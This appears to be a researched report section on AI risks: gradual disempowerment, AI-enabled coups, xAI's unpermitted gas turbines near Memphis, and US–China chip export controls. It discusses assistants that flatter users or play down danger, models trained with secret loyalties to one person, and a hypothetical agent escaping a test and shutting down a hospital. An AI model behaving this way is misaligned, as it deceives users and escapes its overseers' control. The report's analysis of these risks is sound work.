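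Norway is the usual counterexample. It has grown rich on oil since the 1970s and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still depends on citizens who work and pay taxes, most of them outside the oil industry. Its experience shows that strong institutions can survive large oil revenues, but not that they would survive if the state needed nobody's work. Even the general link between oil and dictatorship is uncertain. The political scientist Michael Ross found one in 2001, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found none in 2011.

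### How losses could spread

People who lose influence in one place often try to recover it somewhere else. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for higher taxes on companies, and readers who distrust the government can support a critical newspaper. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* calls relying on this a shell game, because each answer shifts the burden to another institution that also depends less on people. For example, voters may want to tax an AI company that funds political campaigns, supplies the software officials use to draft the tax law, and runs the assistants that explain the law to voters.

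Culture may be the least obvious part of the argument. Societies whose beliefs stopped people from working or raising children have tended to die out or lose to other societies. If machines did the work, a society could adopt such beliefs without immediately becoming weaker. Davidson accepts this but expects consumer choice to limit the damage, because people harmed by AI products will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish. This process may take a long time if the harm is slow, as it was with smoking.

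According to the argument, competition keeps everyone from returning to human control. Suppose human review adds 5% to the cost of a bank's loans. A bank that drops the review can undercut the others, so they drop it too, even if all of them would prefer to keep it. A law requiring review can solve this within one country, but banks abroad may still gain an advantage.

Cowen sees no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would collude against people, but the argument doesn't depend on collusion. Each system could do what its own company or government wants, and people could still lose influence because those companies and governments compete.

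Davidson's objection is more relevant. He can't see how the leaders of America, China and the AI companies would lose control unless AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its owners didn't share. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and their leaders would presumably want to keep their power. Honest AI systems would warn these leaders of the danger and could help them negotiate.

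Davidson also tries to imagine how humans could gradually lose control. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and people who hand more decisions to AI get ahead. They come to believe that this is right, and prefer assistants that play down the danger. People who insist on honest AI become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. Still, in notes he calls very rough, he guesses that total disempowerment with technically well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

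Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI may be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that represented each citizen's interests could make democracy work better. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord is better off with a free and competent legal assistant. But the landlord will have an assistant too, perhaps a better one, and somebody else will decide how both assistants work.

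He would also leave most of the work on this problem until later, when people understand it better and have stronger AI to help. Waiting makes sense for detailed regulations, but less so for measures that depend on bargaining power, because the people who need those measures may have less of it by then.

The most plausible version of the argument is therefore the narrower claim that AI could weaken most people's influence while a small group of owners and officials keeps or increases its own. Nobody has explained as convincingly how that group would also lose power if its AI were aligned.

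### Early signs in the labour market

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

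Another possible explanation is rising interest rates. Rates began to climb in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back. If so, young programmers would have suffered even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing jobs within the same firm and by leaving out technology companies, and the pattern remained. This makes the interest rate explanation less likely, but a firm that needs to save money may still cut junior office jobs first for reasons unrelated to AI.

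By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no significant effect on earnings or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Both studies may be right, since employers can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of existing staff.

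Neither study is a strong test of the argument. A shortage of junior jobs doesn't show that workers in general are losing political influence, and the Danish result concerns models that are now out of date. These results might well appear in the early years if AI eventually made labour unnecessary, but they would probably also appear if AI were an ordinary technology that changed which jobs people do.

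### Early signs in personal and official decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, lead to value judgments that weren't really the user's own, or prompt actions that conflicted with the user's values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common over time, and users tended to rate the risky exchanges more highly. The study doesn't count deference as harmful in itself, since someone can follow a chatbot's advice on removing a stain, for example, without being harmed.

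Those ratings give reason to doubt that obedient AI will strengthen citizens. If people prefer assistants that flatter them, companies have a reason to sell such assistants. But the study measured only the potential for harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards, and it covered only one company's customers.

Doctors may lose skills even when AI improves their work. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one relevant growth in 28.4% of patients before the change, but only 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it supports an account that *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*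 attributes to Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate to AI because they are less efficient than it, lose their own abilities as a result, and become less and less able to resist further delegation.

Governments have also begun to use AI in important decisions. In 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency wrote an AI tool to choose which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs should cancel. ProPublica found that the tool had marked more than 2,000 contracts, and that it read only the beginning of each one and greatly overestimated what some were worth. Veterans Affairs said its staff checked the selection. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave an AI assistant called Diella the title of minister and announced that it would take charge of public tenders, though he kept legal responsibility himself.

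Such cases show that officials are willing to delegate, sometimes carelessly, but not that citizens have less influence than before. Officials can also make bad decisions and ignore the public without AI. A better test would be to track the same kind of decision over many years and check whether complaints, elections and court rulings still change it.

### The deliberate version

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a leader could also bring about this loss of influence on purpose. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that he hadn't carried out an order to drag lawmakers out, and parliament voted against the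 decree within three hours.

If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace those who might refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues especially worry about systems built to obey one person, and about secret loyalties that someone inside an AI company could train into a model before the army or government adopted it. A small group might also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a coup or attack its opponents' computers.

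This danger depends on AI much more capable than today's, and on robots that can guard a building or control a crowd. Armies still need large numbers of people, but a leader wouldn't have to replace everyone. Software that identified disloyal officers or did the work of striking civil servants could help the leader well before an army consisted of machines.

Developers can do more against this version than against the unplanned one, because they can train models to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check them for secret loyalties. They can't do much if the coup's leaders control the company, or if an army trains its own model. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want militaries to buy AI from several suppliers, build systems that refuse illegal orders, and prevent any one person from controlling too many of them. Parliaments and courts, not just the executive, should have access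 to strong models.

Armed forces have so far done little of this in public. The US Department of Defense has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012, but a person loyal to the coup's leader could satisfy that rule. A system that refuses illegal orders would be hard to build, because the two sides may disagree about which orders are legal. It could at least refuse the most clearly illegal ones, such as an order to arrest the members of a parliament.

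### Keeping people in decisions

Chin recommends countering the unplanned version by managing how AI spreads through society and making sure that people's social and economic needs are met. That would deal with poverty, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve people's influence. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes the problem as potentially very important but says it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

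Legislatures can reserve certain decisions for people. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as being refused a loan, though with broad exceptions. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing psychotherapy.

A human overseer can simply approve whatever the computer recommends. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. An official who has two minutes per case and must justify every disagreement with the software will rarely disagree. A better rule would give officials enough time, let them overrule the software without penalty and record how often they do. Legislators should also prioritize judges, police officers and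 senior civil servants over clerks who sort applications, because requiring people in every routine decision would be expensive and unpopular.

Courts have already stopped some automated systems. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system for identifying possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. In Australia an automated scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from benefit recipients based on averaged income figures. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one such debt had no legal basis, and in 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million.

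Robodebt used simple arithmetic, yet it took more than three years to reach that point. By then, many people had paid because they couldn't prove the calculation wrong. Courts can correct an automated system, but only if someone has the money and patience to sue and the government obeys the ruling. They can do little about millions of separate decisions by private companies to hire fewer people, because those decisions are legal.

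### Sharing the income

Governments that rely mainly on taxing work have a good reason to act before wages fall. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that depends on people having jobs. *Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and recommends passing it early, while governments still depend on citizens and have a reason to look after them.

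A token tax would be easy to collect from a few large companies that already count tokens for billing. It would be harder to collect from a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers or uses a service abroad. It would also tax useful and harmful uses alike, and companies could reduce their tax by designing models that process fewer but larger tokens. A tax on profits or capital income avoids some of these problems. But Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that countries would have to coordinate such a tax, because owners could otherwise move their capital to countries with lower taxes.

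Shared ownership gives people a claim to the profits themselves. Norway's oil fund was worth roughly $2 trillion in 2025, but it belongs to the state and pays no individual dividends. Alaska has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after low oil prices led to a budget deficit, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court allowed the cut the following year.

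Alaskans could still vote, and many were angry, but they had no individual right to the money. A fund that gave each citizen shares with voting rights would be harder to cut and would give citizens some influence as well as income. It would need rules against selling the shares, since poor people might otherwise sell theirs early and a few people would end up owning most of the fund. No country appears to have tried this with AI companies on a large scale.

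### Bargaining before the need disappears

Unions have won some limits on AI by going on strike. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. The resulting contract let writers use AI with the company's consent, but companies could not require it or treat AI output as a writer's work. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a contract in 2025 that bars fully automated equipment for six years.

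The workers who won these agreements were hard to replace. A strike is much less of a threat once AI can do the strikers' work, so unions have to bargain before then and need contracts that last. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so most don't have this option. Such limits can also harm others. If automated ports are cheaper, consumers pay for the dockworkers' protection, and ports elsewhere may take some of the business.

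Employers can also preserve skills voluntarily. A hospital could schedule regular colonoscopies without AI, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. A law firm could keep training junior lawyers even if AI could do their routine work. But each firm has an incentive to let others pay for training and then hire the people those firms trained. Subsidies or a training levy on all firms in an industry would reduce that incentive.

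### Measuring influence

Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing ways to measure people's influence, which market prices do not measure. Some useful figures already exist, such as the share of American business output that goes to workers, which fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. However, most of that decline came before generative AI, and workers' share of income is a poor measure of their political influence.

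National statistics offices could begin publishing how many benefit claims, loans and job applications are decided by a computer without a person, how often people appeal, and how often they win. Researchers could repeat Gilens and Page's comparison every few years to see whether policy is becoming less responsive to ordinary citizens. This work would need to start soon, because nobody could tell how much had changed without figures from before AI was widely used.

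Any single measure could mislead. The share of decisions with a human signature would stay high if officials signed everything the software proposed, and the number of appeals might fall either because decisions had improved or because people had given up. An agency could partly address this problem by inserting known errors into a small sample of computer recommendations and counting how many its staff catch before anyone acts on them.

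## Environmental harm: the gas turbines in Memphis

Pollution from a power plant is much easier to measure than people's influence over an economy, and the plant's owner is usually clear. Since 2024 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, has powered data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026. The case is a good test of whether developers can control environmental harm, because xAI trains the model, runs the data centres and chose how to power them.

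To limit environmental harm, Chin recommends more efficient models and data centres, clean power and carbon removal. Chin cites as a precedent the unintended damage that chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners did to the ozone layer before governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out. There appears to be no well-documented case of anyone deliberately using AI to harm the environment. A hacker could in principle use it to make a sewage works release its contents, but the defences would be the same as for other cyberattacks.

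### Turbines first, permits later

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in mid-2024. It ran as many as 35 turbines there without permits, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group cited in IBTimes Australia's *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. County officials considered the turbines temporary and let them run for up to 364 days without a permit.

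In June 2025 SELC gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation. The Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines in July, and xAI removed the unpermitted ones. The company said its emission controls would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", WREG reported. The NAACP and a local group appealed against the permit. The Tri-State Defender reported that in December the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute. The dismissal left open whether xAI had broken the law before it had the permit.

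For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's timetable (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the position that they did need permits. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reports that drone images showed turbines still running in February.

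In March Mississippi granted a permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts (GW). The temporary turbines still had no permits, and their number kept growing. xAI had acknowledged 27 in January. In July Reuters found 59 by reading emails between regulators and xAI's representatives, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). State regulators counted 69 that month. By then the plant had a capacity of about 1.775 GW, which Gaffney compares to the electricity needs of more than 1.4 million homes.

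### What people nearby breathe and hear

The turbines' exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, as well as carbon monoxide, fine particles and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Memphis had bad air before xAI arrived. A national asthma charity named it the country's "asthma capital" in 2024, and the region fails the federal smog standard. About 94% of people living on the Tennessee side within five miles of the Southaven site are Black.

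Several organizations have estimated the pollution from Southaven. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* lists the NAACP's figures for 27 turbines. *Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* (Morales, 2026) gives Reuters' own estimate for about half of the 59 turbines. Earthjustice, a legal group that represents the NAACP alongside SELC, gives figures for the whole unpermitted plant in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

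| Estimated emissions, US tons a year | Nitrogen oxides | Carbon monoxide | Fine particles | Formaldehyde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACP, 27 turbines | 1,700 | 580 | 180 | 19 |
| Reuters, about 30 turbines | 2,500 | 4,000 | not given | 22 |
| Earthjustice, whole plant | over 5,000 | not given | over 400 | over 47 |

An air-quality researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison said that the nitrogen oxides from roughly half the plant would put it among the 25 worst gas plants in the country. All of these figures are calculations of what the turbines could emit, not measurements. The first two estimates agree fairly well on nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde, but Reuters' estimate of carbon monoxide per turbine is about six times the other, probably because the two make different assumptions about the turbines or how hard they run. Monitors on the exhaust stacks would show how much the turbines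 actually emit.

Few measurements of the surrounding air exist, and the best-known ones concern Colossus 1. In 2025 the city of Memphis paid for air tests and reported no dangerous levels, but the tests covered only a couple of days and left out ozone, the main component of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, analysed satellite data for Time magazine and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. Peaks depend partly on the weather and don't reliably indicate what people breathe all year. xAI told the county board that data showed no high pollution levels near its site, according to Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025). No published study appears to link illness in Southaven to the turbines, and one would be hard to establish in a region with a large airport,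 heavy traffic and other industry.

The noise is easier to trace to the turbines. Gaffney compares the constant drone in nearby homes to an aeroplane that never finishes taking off, and writes that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. In June 2026, three residents filed a class action over noise and lost property value. Musk's side has since offered to buy several nearby homes on condition that the sellers stay out of the lawsuit, according to *Pour alimenter son centre de données IA, Colossus 2*, an article on the French news site Demotivateur, which is not a strong source.

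### The lawsuit and xAI's defence

The US Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. The NAACP sued under it in April 2026, asking a federal court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

xAI argued that the turbines were exempt as mobile equipment and that it had relied on the state regulator's advice. It also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that such lawsuits were unconstitutional. The company called its data centres essential to the US government and millions of other users, and warned that losing the turbines would force them to "precipitously shut down", as IBTimes UK's *NAACP Slams Elon Musk's xAI Data Center As A 'Potential Death Sentence'* reports.

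xAI's best defence is the regulator's advice, because a company that asks the responsible authority about a permit and gets a clear answer should normally be able to rely on it. That defence is much weaker after January 2026, when the EPA disagreed with that advice, and xAI more than doubled the number of turbines after that.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in June. It argued that shutting off the power would threaten national security, partly because the armed forces use a version of Grok. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could take part in the case but not end it, and that its security concerns were not relevant to the question (Truthout, *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration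 sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October the judge denied xAI's own motion to dismiss the case. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the court didn't have to follow that view and that the turbines were not mobile.

In November, after a two-day hearing, Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 turbines at xAI's permanent plant (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The NAACP had objected that the permit did not require offsets (cuts in pollution from other sources nearby), although state rules require them in areas that fail the smog standard. Eight of the turbines are converted jet engines, for which the permit sets looser limits on some pollutants.

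At the end of 2026, no court had yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and the federal government had asked for permission to appeal (Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). xAI had agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027.

Around the start of December, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said this would provide almost a gigawatt, a figure TVA did not confirm (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). The connection could replace many of the temporary turbines. But xAI plans to expand the site to 1.7 GW, and company filings list the permanent gas plant as the site's main power source (IT之家, *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电*). Much of the new grid power will therefore probably supply this expansion.

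### What xAI could control

xAI could not enlarge the regional grid by itself, write the permit rules or decide how much computing the world wants. It did decide to start before the grid was ready, to install turbines without waiting for permits, and to put them near people's homes. It could have waited, chosen another site or bought better pollution controls. It also built a very large battery in Memphis, where a satellite image from July shows 720 Tesla units, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. A battery can smooth out demand, but it cannot replace a power source.

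Waiting would have been expensive for xAI. The energy-data firm Cleanview, cited by Gaffney, estimates that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 MW from the first 27 turbines would support about $5–6 billion in yearly revenue. If the court counted each turbine as one violation and imposed the maximum penalty for a whole year, xAI would owe about $1.2 billion. Courts rarely impose the maximum, and Grok may earn less than Cleanview's estimate, but the comparison suggests why a company might prefer to build before the legal dispute is settled.

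A developer has more control over some environmental harms than others. The harms also affect different people, and different authorities oversee them.

| Harm | Who bears it | Who can regulate it around Memphis |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | People worldwide, including future generations | Mainly Congress and the EPA; neither state has a carbon price |
| Air pollution | People living nearby and downwind | The county, the state of Mississippi and the EPA |
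| Water use | Others who depend on the same source | Local utilities, and county and state authorities |
| Higher electricity bills | The utility's other customers | TVA, which sets its own rates, and local utilities |

xAI had the most control over air pollution. If it had built elsewhere with better controls, the people of Southaven would have breathed cleaner air whatever its competitors did. It had less control over worldwide carbon emissions, because other companies might have built more data centres to serve the same customers.

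### Carbon and total demand

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2 had a power capacity of 946 MW. The data centre would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if it always ran at full power, or 6.6 TWh at 80% of full power. Both figures assume that the 946 MW includes cooling.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity use, and 485 TWh in 2025. Colossus 2 at full power would increase the 2025 figure by up to 1.7%. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the agency projected about 945 TWh for 2030, just under 3% of world electricity use. Reaching that from 485 TWh would take growth of about 14% a year, slightly less than the 17% growth in 2025. In the United States, data centres already use 4–5% of electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute expects 9–17% by 2030.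 Such a wide range is a reason not to rely on any single forecast.

Simple gas turbines emit roughly 0.5 to 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If they supplied all 8.3 TWh, Colossus 2 would emit four to five million tonnes a year, or a little over 0.01% of the world's energy-related emissions. This estimate excludes methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines. These emissions are large for one building, but the effect on the climate depends on total emissions, and the IEA expects all data centres together to stay below 1.5% of energy-sector emissions until 2035.

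Grid power would probably be cleaner on average, since about two-fifths of TVA's electricity is nuclear. But a large new customer doesn't make a nuclear plant produce more, and TVA has been building gas plants to meet rising demand, so some of the pollution may move to another town.

### Water and electricity bills

Many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water. The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide use about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to produce their electricity, and that this could double by 2030. This is a tiny share of the world's water use, but a single large site can matter in a dry region or during a drought. xAI has announced an $80 million plant to clean wastewater for cooling, in place of water from the aquifer that supplies Memphis's drinking water. Cooling without evaporation saves water but usually takes more electricity, so a strict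 limit on either water or electricity use may increase use of the other.

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills when utilities build power stations and lines for them and spread the cost over all customers. The independent monitor of PJM, a grid operator serving 13 US states and Washington, DC, attributed about $9.3 billion of one year's costs for reserving generating capacity to actual and expected demand from data centres. But new customers can lower bills where a grid has spare capacity, because they help pay for equipment that already exists. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew.

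Generating power on site protects other customers from most of these costs, though it can raise demand for gas. It also exposed Southaven's residents to much of the resulting pollution. Supplying the same electricity from the grid might have required new lines and power stations paid for by all customers.

### What governments and utilities can do

Air permits deal most directly with the harm in Southaven, because they can require catalytic equipment that removes up to about 90% of nitrogen oxides. US emissions of six common air pollutants have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1970, while the economy has grown severalfold. Much of that decline is due to the Clean Air Act, although the figure includes cars and also reflects changes in industry. But permits can't protect anyone if a regulator exempts the equipment. The right of citizens to sue also mattered in Memphis, where xAI removed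 unpermitted turbines only after the NAACP threatened a lawsuit. A permit for on-site power should be in place before the turbines arrive, since a lawsuit may take longer than the year that "temporary" equipment stays.

Utilities can change the price of connecting to the grid. In 2025 Ohio approved a tariff that makes new data centres pay the utility AEP Ohio for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Requests for connection then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. This drop is good evidence that the tariff deterred speculative projects, which could have led the utility to build too much. It doesn't show that emissions fell, since some developers may have gone elsewhere.

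Texas has used stronger measures. A 2025 law requires new large users to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. By late that year, large users had asked to connect more than 200 GW, over twice the highest demand the state's main grid had ever met. An order in August 2026 paused data-centre connections. A pause gives planners time to work out which projects are real and what they need, but it is too early to know how it affects bills or emissions. Developers who can't connect may wait, move to another state or bring their own turbines, as xAI did. A pause on grid connections therefore needs strict rules for on-site power.

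The European Union relies more on disclosure. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use every year, and the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document the energy their models consume. Many operators failed to report in the first round. Disclosure alone can have some effect. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, found that British companies required to publish their emissions cut them by about 8% compared with similar European firms. It is uncertain whether AI companies, which are growing much faster, would respond the same way.

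Developers can also sign contracts for clean power, and governments can require them to. But a company that buys enough solar power to match its yearly use may still run on gas every night. In *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*, Xu, Ricks and colleagues (2024) modelled the American grid and found that yearly matching did little to reduce emissions in the long run, while matching each hour's use with new clean power reduced them substantially. Google has matched its yearly consumption since 2017, yet its reported emissions rose by 48% between 2019 and 2023.

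Carbon pricing has the strongest evidence of cutting emissions in general. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 schemes and found reductions of 5–21%, or 4–15% after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results. But a carbon price would hardly slow a business as lucrative as AI. At $50 a tonne, it would add about $220,000 to the cost of running a megawatt of gas power for a year, or roughly 2% of the revenue Cleanview expects from that megawatt. The price might still persuade a developer to choose a cleaner source if one were available as quickly, but it would do nothing about noise or water.

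### Could efficiency or AI's benefits make up for the harm?

Efficiency gains have largely offset rising demand before. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that data centres did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more energy. AI models are also quickly becoming more energy-efficient. Google reported in 2025 that the energy needed for a typical text request to its Gemini model had fallen 33-fold in a year.

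Growth in demand has recently outpaced these savings. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than the year before. Cheaper requests encourage people to make more of them, and developers can use the savings to build larger models. Electricity use would probably have grown even faster without the efficiency gains, but they don't limit the total.

AI may reduce emissions in other industries, for example by running factories and buildings more efficiently or helping grids use more wind and solar power. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, several times what it expects data centres to emit. However, it sees nothing yet that would ensure such wide use, and AI can also make oil and gas cheaper to extract. If the cuts happen, they could more than offset the carbon from data centres, because a tonne of carbon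 dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. They would not clean the air in Southaven, because smog harms the people who live near its source.

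## Geopolitical risk: the United States and China

The US Justice Department argued that shutting off xAI's turbines would threaten national security, relying on a common view in Washington that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. Geopolitical risk is the danger that this competition leads to conflict, perhaps war. Chin calls it a second-order risk because the harm would come from the race to develop AI rather than from anything a model does. Chin names no typical trigger, since almost any event could start a war once relations were bad enough.

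### How a race could lead to war

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's attempt to protect itself makes a rival feel less safe. If the United States builds data centres to defend its networks, China can't rule out that the United States will also use them to plan an attack. China then builds more data centres of its own, which seems to confirm American fears.

Governments can also misjudge who is ahead. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but the United States had already committed to building hundreds. The fear of falling behind may be stronger with AI, because AI systems that speed up AI research could make a lead of a few months permanent. Nobody knows whether that would happen, but governments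 may act on the possibility.

Haste can also make the technology more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the danger can grow when the teams know more about one another's progress. Suppose the United States is four months ahead of China and careful safety testing takes six months. If the United States knows how close China is, it has a reason to cut its tests short, and China has a reason to skip its own tests to catch up.

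American policy already reflects some of this reasoning. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When two governments distrust each other, a small incident can escalate. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government might have only hours to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. State-backed hackers already break into networks, so the Chinese government might not believe it was an accident, even if it was.

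Chin uses the Cold War as a precedent. The two superpowers never fought each other directly, but they made local wars, such as those in Vietnam and Afghanistan, much worse. The comparison may be too reassuring, because both superpowers knew what a nuclear war would do to them, whereas a government that expects to win an AI race may see less reason for restraint.

A developer has little influence over any of this. It can keep its agents contained, protect its weights from theft, report accidents quickly and stop telling politicians that only a faster race will keep the country safe. But even a careful developer can't control how one government interprets another's intentions.

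### Export controls on chips

The United States has tried to protect its lead mainly by limiting China's access to the chips that train and run AI models. The rules have changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules |
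| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence even for the H20, a weaker chip made for China |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, and Nvidia agrees to give the US government 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | The government allows sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for a 25% cut |
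| November 2026 | Exporters need licences to ship advanced chips to five more countries, to stop Chinese firms from using them remotely |

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, so the decision to sell it was a large concession. China has made little use of that concession. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "a paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips instead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also described the H200 as the best chip China could buy under licence. Three days earlier, however, Nvidia had told investors that it had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China (Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*). Both statements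 can be true, because a licence allows a company to sell chips but doesn't require it to.

The newest rule addresses a different gap, which is that Chinese companies can rent time on chips in other countries instead of importing them. Since 19 November, exporters have needed licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

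Smugglers supply some of the chips that China can't buy legally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases give firmer evidence, but only about small parts of the trade. On 8 December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Trump said the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China.

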